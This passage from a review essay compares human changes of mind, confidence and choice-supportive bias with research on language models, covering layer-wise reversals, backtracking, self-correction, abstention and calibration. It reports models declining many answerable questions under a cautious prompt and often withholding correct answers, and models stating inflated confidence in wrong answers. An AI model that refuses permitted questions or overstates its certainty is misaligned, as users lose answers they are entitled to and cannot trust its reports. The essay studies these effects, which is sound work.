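Some of these early leads mean very little. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, applied a refined version of the lens to four models and found that the top-ranked token after the first layer is usually a very common word. In Pythia-6.9B, later layers replaced roughly 80% or more of these guesses. At that stage the model has barely combined the words of the question, so the guess does not reflect a choice of answer.

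On multiple-choice questions, the valid options become the model's top-ranked answers in the first half of the network, and the later layers select among them. Gupta and colleagues confirmed this by copying activations from a question about whether a text was positive or negative into a question with options A to D. The model still answered with a letter when they did this at an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they did it at a later one. *The Hard Decision Layer* (2026) reports that the ranking of the options stops changing at a fixed layer, the 25th in one Qwen model. This somewhat resembles reaching a decision bound, except that people reach a bound sooner when the evidence is strong, while the layer stays the same.

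Hu, Lepori and Franke (2025), in *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes*, looked for layers where a tempting wrong answer is ahead. The capital of Illinois is Springfield, for example, but Chicago is much bigger. At each layer l, they calculated

Δ(l) = log p(Springfield) − log p(Chicago)

which is negative wherever Chicago leads. If m is the lowest value at any layer and Δ(L) is the value at the last one, their "change of mind" score is

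CoM = min(0, Δ(L)) − m

when m is below zero, and 0 otherwise. Suppose Δ falls to −2 in the middle layers, where Chicago is about seven times as probable as Springfield, and ends at +1. The score is 2. If Δ ends at −0.5 instead, the score is still 1.5, although the model prefers "Chicago". The score therefore measures how far the model retreats from the wrong answer, whether or not it reaches the right one.

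Across 18 language models, scores were generally higher for questions with a tempting wrong answer, though not for logic puzzles or a test of gender stereotypes. Mid-sized models showed the strongest reversals. On the questions about capitals, OLMo-2 13B favoured the big city in its middle layers and the capital at the end. The much smaller GPT-2 favoured the big city throughout, and the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 favoured the capital throughout. Hu and colleagues also had 56 people type the names of the same capitals. Adding measures of how a model's preference changed across layers often gave better predictions of people's accuracy, speed and typing corrections than using the model's final probabilities alone. Some of the same questions therefore seem to be hard for both models and people, though not necessarily for the same reasons.

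These reversals all happen before the model has output anything. In the accumulation model of human choice, the running total of evidence can also favor "left" for a while before it reaches the bound for "right", and this doesn't count as a change of mind. A middle layer's preference for Chicago resembles this competition between options before a choice more than a correction after one.

Looped models come closer, because they can stop at any point. In *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, Cui and Ye (2026) studied Huginn, a 3.5-billion-parameter model that repeatedly passes its internal state through the same four layers. Its developers trained it with varying numbers of passes, so the answer researchers read after any pass is the one the model would give if it stopped there. Cui and Ye ran 30 passes on each of 260 four-option questions. They counted a reversal when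 one answer led for at least three passes, then a different one led for at least three and became the final answer.

The model reversed its answer in 32% of cases. When asked how to classify starfish, for example, it first settled on "fish" and then switched to "echinoderm". In 72% of reversals, the abandoned answer was the wrong option closest in meaning to the question. The new answer was correct in 52% of reversals.

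Cui and Ye report that accuracy was 34% higher when the model reversed its answer than when it did not, and conclude that revising makes the model more accurate. But the questions on which it reversed may differ from the others in ways that affect accuracy. If the 34% is a relative gain, the model was right only about 39% of the time when it did not reverse. Their breakdown of abandoned answers includes only wrong ones, so it doesn't show how often the model abandoned a correct answer.

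### Reversals between tokens

Once a model has written an answer, every later token can depend on it. A provisional answer written during reasoning commits the model only partly, like a hand that has started moving but not yet reached a target. Later tokens are therefore a better counterpart than later layers to the processing that follows a person's choice.

| | Late evidence in people | Later layers | Later tokens |
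|---|---|---|---|
| Is there an answer to reverse? | Yes, the hand is moving | No, only a temporary lead | Yes, in writing |
| What can change the result? | The last 300 to 400 milliseconds of the display | Further processing of the same text | Text the model has just written |
| How much processing can follow? | A few tenths of a second | The remaining layers | Thousands of tokens |
| What does a reversal cost? | Turning the arm | Nothing extra | More words |

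A language model receives the whole question before it writes its first word, so it has no unread part of a display left to process. Unless it can search the web or use another tool, anything it discovers later must come from the question, what it learned in training, or what it infers from the two.

To reverse an answer, a model also only has to write more words, with no arm movement to redirect, so any tendency to keep an answer must come from its training or from the text so far.

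The model's earlier answer also stays readable word for word, along with the steps that led to it. For example, a model can return to the third line of its working and find a wrong sign. In this respect, a reasoning model is more like a person checking a sum on paper than a person whose hand swerves mid-movement. The drawback is that the wrong line also remains available as input to everything the model writes afterwards.

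### What makes a reasoning model backtrack

In research on reasoning models, backtracking means abandoning the current approach and trying another. This is broader than a change of mind, because a model can drop an approach before it has reached any answer. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) compared five reasoning models with five ordinary ones on 100 tasks, using GPT-4o to label each sentence. The reasoning models wrote about twice as many sentences, and a larger share of those sentences backtracked or expressed uncertainty.

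The researchers found a direction for backtracking by averaging a model's activations around backtracking passages and subtracting its overall average. Adding this direction while the model worked on new tasks increased backtracking, and subtracting it reduced backtracking. The effect held in three reasoning models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. This shows that researchers can control the behaviour, but not that the direction normally responds to mistakes.

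Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, investigated where the direction comes from. They studied a base model, Llama-3.1-8B, and a reasoning model that DeepSeek made by training it on the written reasoning of R1, a much larger DeepSeek model. They gave both models the same reasoning text and calculated a backtracking direction from each one's activations. They got the best results from tokens about 8 to 13 places before the backtracking began, usually near the start of the previous sentence, and from around the tenth of 32 layers.

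The two directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.74, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. When the researchers added the base model's direction to the reasoning model, it wrote "wait" and "hmm" much more often. Adding either direction to the base model had no such effect. The base model already represented something that the reasoning model uses to trigger backtracking, but did not use it to backtrack. The base model's direction didn't directly raise the probability of words like "wait", so it probably represents something more abstract.

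It is unclear what the backtracking direction represents. Ward and colleagues found it active throughout the model's reasoning, sometimes with no backtracking nearby, and the model sometimes backtracked without it. Adding random noise to the activations also made the model write "wait" more often, though less than the backtracking direction did, so part of the effect could be a general reaction to disturbed activations. An error signal would have to be stronger after errors, but the researchers counted words and did not test this. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that reasoning models may use the signal at the post-answer position to trigger backtracking, but this is a conjecture.

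How a model learned to reason seems to matter. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) describes hybrids in which a base model writes the solution and a reasoning model influences only its style of reasoning. Wherever the two models disagree about the next token, a classifier uses the reasoning model's activations to pick one of 5 to 15 kinds of reasoning step, such as checking a result. The researchers then prompt that kind of step by adding a direction to the base model's activations.

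Four of the reasoning models had learned to reason through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its own successful solutions. For these models, the hybrids closed about 76% of the gap in maths accuracy between the base and reasoning models while steering only about 5% to 12% of tokens. In two of them, choosing the kind of step at random reduced the share of the gap closed from about 77% to between 20% and 28%. For four models trained by distillation, which uses a stronger model's written solutions, the hybrids closed only about 11% of the gap.

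Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use abilities it already has, whereas distillation teaches it new ones. They acknowledge that a better method of finding directions might narrow this difference. The model that Ward and colleagues studied is distilled, and its hybrid recovered almost nothing. This fits Ward and colleagues' finding that neither direction made the base model backtrack. Distillation can reuse something already in the base model and still have to build the behaviour that depends on it.

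If reinforcement learning mainly teaches timing, the important question for error monitoring is whether models check their work when they are more likely to be wrong. Results from the hybrids don't settle this, because checking every few steps could also raise accuracy.

### How often reflection corrects an answer

In an early test of self-correction, *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2024), Huang and colleagues asked models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to review their answers without outside feedback, and accuracy generally fell. Some earlier successes had depended on using the correct answers to decide when to stop revising. The models predate the current kind of reasoning training, so the result is mainly of historical interest, but it showed that revision can introduce more errors than it corrects. This is easy to overlook because, as Liu and colleagues point out,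 researchers often use the word "metacognition" for any reflection and revision.

In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured what reflection adds in newer models. They collected 3,427 maths solutions from each of eight reasoning models, with 7 to 685 billion parameters. Another model marked every line containing a possible final answer, and human reviewers judged 94% of a sample of these marks correct. The researchers then compared each answer with the next one in the same solution.

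More than 90% of the models' reflections left the answer unchanged. In most cases, fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Text after the first answer made up 17% to 48% of all tokens, depending on the model, but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

These figures understate how useful reflection is, because most first answers on such tests are already right. A better measure is the share of errors that reflection repairs. In a separate experiment, Kang and colleagues stopped the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 as soon as a detector found its first answer. Average accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%. The model therefore got about 19 of every 100 problems wrong when stopped early and about 15 wrong when allowed to continue, which is roughly a fifth fewer errors. Reflection may not account for all of that reduction, because the detector may sometimes have stopped the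 model before it finished its first attempt.

A reflection that confirms a correct answer can still be a real check, just as a person who checks a correct sum should get the same total. The gains in accuracy show that these models corrected more answers than they made wrong, so their revisions were at least somewhat selective. But the word "wait" is a poor sign of revision, since most of the text after a first answer only repeats or confirms it.

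d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, reach a harsher conclusion about "aha" moments, where a model appears to switch strategy after a sudden insight. In more than a million reasoning traces, these shifts were rare, did not become more common with training and seldom improved accuracy. The researchers regard them as symptoms of unstable reasoning. Still, when they made models reconsider at moments of high entropy, where a model spreads its probability over many possible tokens, accuracy reliably improved. A forced second look can therefore help when the model is uncertain, even though models' spontaneous shifts seldom do.

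Training seems to improve a model's first answers more than its ability to correct them. Kang and colleagues trained two models on solutions that contained between one and six successive answers and eventually reached the right one. Training on the longest solutions gave about 4 points higher accuracy than training on the shortest. Nearly all of this gain came from better first answers, and only 0.3 points came from reflection. Reinforcement learning had a similar effect in two other models, raising the accuracy of first answers by 4.6 and 7.7 points but adding no more than 0.3 points through reflection.

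The researchers also varied the share of training examples that contained a successful correction, from none to all. In the trained models, the chance that a right answer came directly after a wrong one stayed between about 4% and 6%, with no upward trend. This may be because the examples show what a correction looks like, but a model also has to work out where its own solution went wrong.

Models may be able to correct more errors than they normally do. Tsui's *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) placed the same error either in a user's message or in the model's own unfinished response. The 14 models tested often corrected the error in the user's message but not in their own response. Tsui calls this the self-correction blind spot, which averaged 64.5% across the models. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced it by 89.3%.

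In these cases, the models mostly seem to have been able to correct the error but lacked a prompt to check. This doesn't contradict the results on training, because Tsui planted errors that the models could often fix, while the wrong answers in the maths study came from the models' own best attempts. Similarly, Gemma corrected GPT-4o's wrong trivia answers far more often than its own. A planted error is also not fully the model's own mistake, because the model's reasoning didn't produce it.

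### Restarts after researchers push a model off topic

In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.3-70B to explain everyday and technical subjects. They induced errors by steering its activations towards an unrelated topic throughout the response. In one case, the model began an explanation of probability by describing standing, sitting and lying positions. It then wrote that it had made a mistake and started again, this time mostly about probability. Llama-3.3-70B is not a reasoning model and was not specifically trained to correct itself.

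Another model, Claude 4.5 Haiku, divided each response into attempts and scored each attempt for relevance. Of Llama's 4,877 steered responses, 7.4% contained a restart, and in 3.8% the last attempt scored higher than the first. Four smaller models restarted and improved in fewer than 1% of responses. Without steering, no model restarted in any of 7,892 responses.

These restarts might mean that Llama had noticed the interference with its activations, or the text alone could have caused them. To test the second possibility, McKenzie and colleagues took the beginnings of responses in which the steered model had corrected itself and gave them to an unsteered copy as the start of its own response. The unsteered copy corrected itself in 7% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% for the steered model in a matched comparison. About 95% of the unsteered copy's corrections succeeded, compared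 with about half of the steered model's.

Reading the off-topic text is therefore enough to trigger a correction, without any signal from the disturbance. This counts as error monitoring in a broad sense, because the model responds to a fault in its own output. But the model can do this without special access to how it produced that output, just as an author can find mistakes by rereading a draft. Even the undisturbed model usually failed to correct itself, which resembles Tsui's blind spot.

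The correction still depends on processing inside the model. When McKenzie and colleagues switched off 26 internal features that respond differently to on-topic and off-topic answers, the restart rate fell from 7.4% to 5.5%. Switching off random features did not reduce successful restarts. The 26 features could be part of how the model detects that its text doesn't fit the question. The researchers do not claim to have found a dedicated monitoring system, because some of the features seem to concern the structure of the text instead.

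Telling Llama to get back on track if it noticed itself going off topic raised its restart rate from 7.4% to 31.7%, but the share of restarts that helped stayed at about half. The researchers also trained the smaller Llama-3.1-8B on artificial examples of a model going off topic, admitting the error and recovering. As they increased the proportion of these examples, Llama-3.1-8B restarted more often, but its restarts were no more likely to succeed.

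This agrees with what Kang and colleagues found in maths using different tasks and models. In both studies, training on examples of correction did not make correction more successful. However, McKenzie and colleagues tried only one training method, and continued steering may have limited how much any restart could improve the response.

### Written reasoning compared with accumulating evidence

Xue, Wilson and Xiong (2026), in *Counting on Thinking*, adapted the kind of task that neuroscientists use to study accumulation. They showed seven models a series of letters, one per turn, and asked which of two target letters had appeared more often. The ideal solution is a running total,

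z_i = z_(i−1) + x_i

where x_i is +1 for one target letter, −1 for the other and 0 for anything else. This is the same running total as in the human model, but without noise or decision bounds. In the basic version there were 40 letters, so the two targets might appear 22 and 18 times.

The models did about as well as guessing when they had to answer immediately, and they gave far too much weight to the last few letters. They did much better when they reasoned first, giving nearly equal weight to every letter. In the examples the researchers inspected, the models went back through the letters and wrote down counts, which they appeared to use for the answer. The researchers did not test whether the models already held a running total internally before they began to reason.

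A model can therefore have received all its input but not yet properly combined the evidence in it. This uncombined evidence is the closest counterpart in a language model to post-decision evidence. Written reasoning can bring in information that an immediate answer missed, as late processing does in people. The experiment shows this only indirectly, because the models did not give a first answer and then revise it. Xue and colleagues also ran no human version for comparison.

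The resemblance to human changes of mind is weaker when a model checks an answer it has already written. In a moving-dots experiment, the last dots drift the same way whatever the person chose, but a model's later reasoning depends on what it has already written. If it misreads the problem, it may repeat the mistake in every check, so a thousand more tokens can add little independent evidence. This may be one reason most reflections confirm the first answer.

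The amount of checking doesn't follow the human pattern either. People take longer to decide when evidence is weak, and Kang and colleagues found that models likewise write more before their first answer to a hard problem. After that, however, the models reflected more often on easy problems than on hard ones. A process that gathered evidence until it was confident enough would do the opposite. Such a process would also stop early in the letter task if one letter was well ahead, but the length of the reasoning depended mainly on the number of letters and much less on the difference between the counts.

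## How confidence governs action in people and in language models

Kang and colleagues found that reasoning models check their work more on easy problems than on hard ones, the opposite of what we would expect if confidence controlled checking. Confidence might still control simpler decisions, such as whether to answer a question at all. Researchers who study such decisions in people and animals usually divide them into two stages. In the first, the brain estimates the probability, C, that a choice is correct. In the second, it acts on the choice only if C exceeds a threshold, T.

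The best confidence threshold for answering depends on the reward for each outcome. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 unit of juice, a wrong one earns nothing, and declining to answer earns 0.8. If C is the probability that the answer is correct, answering earns C units on average, so it is better than declining only when C is above 0.8. If declining earned 0.3, answering would be the better choice even for some answers that were more likely wrong than right. Frequent refusals can therefore come from low confidence or from a high threshold.

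Animals, people and models do not switch sharply at the threshold, so researchers describe the second stage with a smooth curve:

P(decline) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(T − C)/τ))

When confidence, C, equals the threshold, T, the chance of declining is one half. The policy temperature, τ, determines how gradually that chance falls as confidence rises. With T at 0.8 and τ at 0.1, the chance of declining is 73% at a confidence of 0.7 and 27% at a confidence of 0.9.

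### Opting out, waiting and looking again

In *Representation of Confidence Associated with a Decision by Neurons*, Kiani and Shadlen (2009) gave two monkeys a decision of this kind. The monkeys watched moving dots for up to 900 milliseconds and, after a delay, looked at one of two targets to report the direction. They got a drink if they were correct and nothing if they were wrong. On a random half of the trials, a third target appeared at least half a second after the dots had gone. Looking at this "sure bet" earned a guaranteed drink about 80% as large. The monkeys could not know whether the sure bet would appear, so they had to decide on a direction every time.

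The monkeys took the sure bet more often when the motion was weak or brief. When they turned it down, they were more accurate than on equally difficult trials where it never appeared. If they had only learned that difficult trials are risky, without estimating their confidence in each choice, they could not have picked out the trials they were likely to get right from others of equal difficulty. The researchers found the same advantage when they showed identical dot patterns repeatedly, which suggests that the monkeys' confidence also reflected variation inside the brain.

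The researchers also recorded from 70 neurons in the parietal cortex whose firing follows the accumulated evidence for one direction. When these neurons fired at an intermediate level, favouring neither direction strongly, the monkeys were more likely to take the sure bet. This difference in firing was present before the third target appeared. The choice and the confidence in it could therefore come from one signal, as the first-order account proposes. *A population representation of the confidence in a decision* (Zylberberg and Shadlen, 2025) likewise found that, shortly before a monkey reports its choice, parietal neurons carry information about whether that choice is correct.

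Waiting time gives a graded measure of confidence, whereas a sure bet shows only whether confidence was above or below a threshold. In an experiment Kumaran describes, a rat smells a mixture of two odours and goes left or right depending on which is stronger. It then either waits for a reward that arrives after an unpredictable delay or leaves and starts a new trial. Waiting is worthwhile only if the choice was probably right, and the rats were more willing to wait when a model of their decision predicted higher confidence. *Contributions of anterior cingulate cortex and basolateral amygdala to decision confidence* reports another rat experiment, in which waiting time reflected confidence much more faithfully than reaction time did.

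Confidence and accuracy usually rise and fall together, so it is hard to show that confidence itself drives behaviour. *Subjective Confidence Predicts Information Seeking in Decision Making* separated the two by giving people either weak evidence or more variable evidence. People were equally accurate in both conditions, but when the evidence was more variable they were less confident and more often chose to gather more information before answering. The experiment had 20 participants, and a preregistered replication with 50 gave the same result.

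*A Postdecisional Neural Marker of Confidence Predicts Information-Seeking in Decision-Making* reports that lower confidence predicted more requests to see a coloured display again, even after the analysis accounted for the colours, accuracy and response times. The displays varied in their average colour and in the spread of their colours. A wider spread might make people want another look for reasons unrelated to confidence, but it no longer had a significant effect once the analysis included confidence. The researchers measured confidence on separate trials where people could not ask for another look, so that option could not influence the ratings.

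### When language models decline to answer

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) took the same precaution with language models. In the first of four phases, GPT-4o, DeepSeek 671B, Qwen 80B and Gemma 3 27B answered 1,000 factual questions, each with four options and no way to decline. The researchers recorded the log-probability confidence of each answer and then asked the model for a verbal confidence rating. They rescaled the log-probability confidence to match accuracy on a separate set of questions, which improves calibration without changing how the answers rank by confidence.

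In the second phase, the models saw the same questions with a fifth option for declining. The prompt warned that some questions might have no correct answer and that it was "better to be safe than sorry", although every question had one. GPT-4o, which had answered 63.7% correctly in the first phase, now abstained on 56.6%. The researchers modelled its decisions as

P(abstain) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(β₀ + β_C × C)))

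where C is the log-probability confidence from the first phase. This is the same curve as before, with a threshold of −β₀/β_C and a policy temperature of 1/|β_C|. They report a threshold of about 77%, from a version that also includes question difficulty, and a temperature of about 20 percentage points. However, the coefficients they list for confidence alone, 2.75 and −4.87, put the threshold at 56%. The exact figure is therefore uncertain, and the cautious prompt probably raised it.

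Confidence had about ten times as large an effect on GPT-4o's abstention as any other factor in Kumaran and colleagues' statistical model. They included other factors because hard questions might both lower confidence and make models decline, which could explain why confidence predicts abstention. They measured difficulty by how often GPT-4o answered each question correctly over 20 runs with the options in different positions. They also measured how closely Wikipedia text matched the question, and used ten numerical summaries of the question's topic and wording. These summaries captured only 23% of the variation between questions, so the control for wording was incomplete. In Gemma, difficulty still predicted abstention after the analysis accounted for confidence.

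Confidence was the best of these predictors, but it left much of GPT-4o's behaviour unexplained. On a scale from 0 (no better than assuming a constant abstention rate) to 1 (perfect prediction), confidence alone scored 0.106 and all the predictors together scored 0.139. Abstaining also raised accuracy by only 5.4 points, from when GPT-4o had to answer everything to 69.1% on the questions it chose to answer. If the option to abstain changed none of its other answers, about 60% of the answers it withheld would have been correct.

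The researchers also tested a fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, but left it out of the analysis because it abstained on only 4% of questions, which made it hard to estimate what drove its abstentions. Llama might have had a very low confidence threshold for answering, or it might not have used its confidence at all. The results therefore describe only the four models that abstained more often, and their abstention rates varied widely, from 27% to 82%.

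### Changing confidence and changing the threshold

In the third phase, the researchers steered Gemma 3 27B to test whether confidence causes abstention. They took 50 questions that Gemma had answered correctly when it could also abstain. It had strongly favoured its answer over abstaining in half of them, and only narrowly in the other half. The researchers used the difference between Gemma's average activations in the two groups as the steering direction, which they added just before it answered 500 other questions. Without steering, Gemma abstained on about 28% of these. The strongest steering towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest towards high confidence reduced it to 7.0%.

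The effect is large, but it is not clear that the researchers were steering confidence. The direction separates cases where Gemma was about to answer firmly from cases where it nearly abstained, so adding the direction could push the model directly towards or away from the fifth option without first changing any estimate of whether its answer is right.

Kumaran and colleagues attribute 67% of the effect to a shift in probability between abstaining and the real answers, and 26% to a change in how the model acts on its confidence. This analysis does not resolve the difficulty, because the shift in probability is nearly the same thing as the change in behaviour it is supposed to explain. Gemma always chose the most probable option, so it abstained exactly when abstaining, the fifth option, was more probable than any of the other four.

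A comparable experiment in monkeys intervened at an earlier stage, affecting the evidence, not the opt-out response. In *Focal optogenetic suppression in macaque area MT biases direction discrimination*, researchers used light to suppress neurons in a brain area that processes visual motion. This temporarily biased both the monkeys' choices of direction and their confidence, as measured with a sure bet.

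Kumaran found better evidence in Gemma 4 31B that a state related to confidence influences what the model does. The evidence is better because it uses a direction based on the model's state just after it had answered, before any mention of abstaining, rather than on decisions about abstaining. The direction separated answers with high verbal confidence from those with low verbal confidence, and Kumaran removed the part it shared with log-probability confidence. Pushing Gemma towards low confidence along this direction made it withhold more answers. Pushing the other way had a smaller effect, perhaps because Gemma withheld only about 15% of its answers to begin with.

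In the fourth phase of the earlier study, the researchers tried to change the threshold instead. They told the models to abstain if their confidence was below T%, and varied T from 0 to 100. GPT-4o abstained more often as T rose, and its confidence from the first phase affected abstention about as strongly as the instruction did. But it did not follow the instruction exactly. The instructed threshold at which it abstained half of the time, in percent, was roughly

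T₅₀ = 1.80 × C − 97.6

A model that followed the instruction would have T₅₀ equal to C. But at 80% confidence, GPT-4o abstained half of the time when T was only 46%. Even with T at zero, when it should never abstain, the fitted rule predicts that it would abstain half of the time at 54% confidence. GPT-4o may have been too cautious, or its own estimate of its accuracy may have been lower than the log-probability confidence that the researchers used for C.

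Gemma hardly responded to the original instruction. The researchers generated 20 paraphrases and used the one that produced the most abstention when the confidence threshold, T, was 100%. Thirteen of the 20 produced abstention rates above 80% at that setting, so the result does not depend on one particular wording. But users cannot assume that a model will apply a confidence threshold they give it.

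### An estimate of accuracy or a readiness to commit

In all four models, verbal confidence helped predict abstention even after controlling for log-probability confidence. This is surprising, because verbal confidence was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. The result suggests that verbal confidence contains information that matters for the decision to abstain but has little to do with whether the answer is correct.

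This fits Kumaran's finding that verbal confidence predicts whether a model will stand by its answer better than whether the answer is right. Kumaran modelled the task on the waiting rats. When a model rated its confidence, it did not know that it would later have to show its answer to a fictitious user or say "I don't know". The comparison rests on a simple difference:

gap = AUROC for the decision − AUROC for correctness

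Log-probability confidence predicted the decision and correctness about equally well, with an average gap close to zero, compared with 0.16 for verbal confidence. In the four models that answered without written reasoning, log-probabilities also separated right from wrong answers better than verbal confidence did, with AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.80 compared with 0.53 to 0.65.

The gap for verbal confidence also appeared in four reasoning models (Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2, gpt-oss-120B and Qwen 3 235B in its thinking mode). Each model answered four sets of questions, and the gap was positive in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and question set, with a median of 0.16. Log-probabilities were available for only seven combinations, and verbal confidence predicted correctness better than they did in four of those. A reasoning model has usually settled on an answer before it writes the final version, so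 the probability of the answer token reveals little about earlier doubts.

A gap between how well verbal confidence predicts a model's decision to withhold an answer and how well it predicts correctness does not by itself show that confidence measures something other than accuracy. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model rates 100 answers at 90% and another 100 at 60%, so that 90 of the first group and 60 of the second are correct. If the model withholds every answer rated below 75%, its ratings predict that decision perfectly, with an AUROC of 1. They predict correctness with an AUROC of only 0.70, because many answers rated at 60% are correct and a few rated at 90% are wrong. The resulting gap of 0.30 is nearly twice what Kumaran found.

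Kumaran recognises this and relies instead on the part of verbal confidence that log-probability confidence does not explain. This part predicted the decision but not whether the answer was correct. Kumaran argues that if verbal confidence were just a noisy estimate of accuracy, the unexplained part would be noise and would predict neither. On this view, verbal confidence partly measures how ready the model is to commit to its answer.

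This argument works only if the noise in the rating is separate from the noise in the decision. A model that mistakenly believes it knows a lot about opera will rate its opera answers too highly and will also stand by them. The mistake will then predict the model's decisions but not whether its answers are correct, which is the pattern Kumaran found. In this case, confidence could still be an estimate of accuracy, though a poor one. Monkeys' confidence in the sure-bet task also deviates from their accuracy, and *Bayesian inference with incomplete knowledge explains perceptual confidence* attributes this to reasonable inference from incomplete knowledge.

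Changing the penalty for wrong answers could distinguish the two readings. If the penalty rose sharply, a model should be less ready to commit to an answer, but its estimate of the probability that it is right should stay the same. Researchers could test this by telling a model the penalty before it rates its confidence and checking whether the rating falls. In both abstention studies, the models rated their confidence before they were told anything about withholding answers, so the results cannot distinguish the readings. They do show that something unrelated to accuracy affects both a model's stated confidence and its behavior.

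### Relying on a model's stated confidence

On either reading, it is a mistake to treat a model's stated confidence as the probability that it is right. When a model gives high confidence in an answer and then keeps that answer, keeping it adds little evidence that the answer is right, because the same mistake may have caused both.

Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, measured how far stated confidence departs from accuracy in 11 models. On average, the models were 88% confident and 79% correct. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so these averages may not apply to newer ones. They also hide large differences between tasks and between models:

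| Model and task | Stated confidence | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, law-school logic questions | 86% | 36% |
| o3, law-school logic questions | 82% | 97% |
| o3, reading comprehension | 76% | 98% |
| All models, age at death to within 1 year | 34% | 10% |
| All models, age at death to within 20 years | 81% | 92% |

The last two rows come from a test that the researchers designed to vary only difficulty. Each question gives the model an American's sex and current age. The model guesses the person's age at death and states the probability that the guess is within a given number of years. Official life tables supply the true probability. The models were overconfident when the range was narrow and underconfident when it was wide. People show the same pattern, which psychologists call the hard-easy effect. It can occur without general overconfidence. A model that said "80%" every time would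 be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones because its confidence did not respond to difficulty.

Reasoning models did better on this test. The correlation between their stated confidence and the true probability averaged 0.94, compared with 0.48 for the other models. Some of this advantage may come from memory. Another model, acting as a judge, found clear signs in about 71% of responses from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro that they had used specific values from the life tables. The hard-easy effect remained in the responses without such signs.

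Written reasoning doesn't guarantee good self-assessment either. In one task, Michael and colleagues gave each model ready-made answers, told it they were its own, and asked how likely they were to be right. About half were false. OpenAI's o3 had an average confidence of 54%, close to the 52% of answers that were right, but Claude Sonnet 4, also a reasoning model, averaged 96%.

For the three models that provided token probabilities, stated confidence was usually slightly better calibrated, so token probabilities are not always a better substitute. This is compatible with Kumaran's results, which concern AUROC rather than calibration. The models in the calibration study had also written their reasoning first, which tends to make the final answer token look almost certain.

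Anyone who acts on a model's stated confidence needs to check it against that model's accuracy on the kind of question they will ask, separately for easy and hard questions. Suppose a company sends an answer to a human reviewer whenever the model states less than 80% confidence. If the model's confidence varies too little with difficulty, reviewers will see too many correct answers to easy questions, and wrong answers to hard questions will go out without review.

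## How making a choice changes what people later believe and remember

Low confidence prompts people to look at the evidence again, but by then they have often made a choice, and that choice can affect what they see, like and remember. Some influence is reasonable because a choice is evidence about the right answer, as in Fleming and Daw's second-order account. In many experiments, however, the choice influences people more than its value as evidence justifies.

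Psychologists often group these different effects as choice-supportive bias, the tendency to judge an option more favourably, or as more likely to be correct, because one chose it. People misremember the options they chose as better than they were, and may come to like them more. When they estimate something they have just judged, their estimate leans towards that judgement. They also give more weight to later evidence that supports their choice than to evidence against it, which is confirmation bias. Confirmation bias matters most for error monitoring, because people rely on later evidence to reverse a wrong choice.

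### Memory for choices, including choices nobody made

Mather, Shafir and Johnson (2000), in *Misremembrance of Options Past*, asked people to choose between two options, such as two job candidates, each with good and bad features. Later, participants saw a list of features and said which option each feature had belonged to, or whether it was new. They tended to assign good features to the option they had chosen and bad ones to the option they had rejected.

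The proposed explanation is that people often remember a feature but not which candidate it belonged to. They then infer this from what seems plausible, and it seems plausible that they chose the better candidate. Alternatively, people might have paid more attention to the strengths of the candidate they were about to choose. Henkel and Mather (2007), in *Memory attributions for choices*, separated these explanations by misleading some participants about which option they had chosen. These participants' memories favoured the option they believed they had chosen, regardless of which one they had picked. At least part of the bias must therefore arise when people remember the options rather than when they choose between them.

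People can also accept a choice they never made, and defend it. In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people pairs of photographed faces and asked which was more attractive. On 3 of 15 trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected, and asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed only about a quarter of the swaps. Otherwise they explained the choice readily, sometimes by pointing to a feature that only the wrong face had. The researchers call this choice blindness. (The same trick is easy to play on a language model, by attributing to it an answer it never gave.)

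People who explain their choice by citing a feature of the rejected face can't be reporting why they chose the other one. Choice blindness is therefore good evidence that people sometimes construct their reasons afterwards. It is weaker evidence about error monitoring. People can correct a wrong key press within a fraction of a second, but they may have little reason to keep checking which of two strangers' faces they preferred.

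### Liking an option more after choosing it

Brehm (1956), in *Postdecision changes in the desirability of alternatives*, had people rate kitchen appliances and then choose one of two as a gift. When they rated the appliances again, the chosen one had gone up and the rejected one had gone down. Psychologists call the gap between these changes the spread:

spread = (change in rating of chosen item) − (change in rating of rejected item)

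The usual explanation is cognitive dissonance. People feel uncomfortable about having turned down something they like, and they relieve the discomfort by adjusting their preferences. Another explanation is that people infer what they like from their own choices. Experiments with this design gave the same result for half a century. Then Chen and Risen (2010), in *How choice affects and reflects preferences*, pointed out that the design would produce a spread even if nobody's preferences changed.

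Suppose someone's true liking for a jazz album is 6 out of 10 and for a folk album 8, and neither changes. Ratings are noisy, and the first time both albums happen to get a 7. The researcher assumes the person likes them equally and asks them to choose one.

| | True liking | First rating | Second rating, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jazz album | 6 | 7 | 6 |
| Folk album | 8 | 7 | 8 |

The person will usually choose the folk album, because they like it more. The spread is then (8 − 7) − (6 − 7) = 2, which looks like a change in preference. If the choice is noisy and they choose folk only 80% of the time, the average spread is 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 2 = 1.2. The person already preferred folk, but this showed only in the choice and the second ratings, not in the first.

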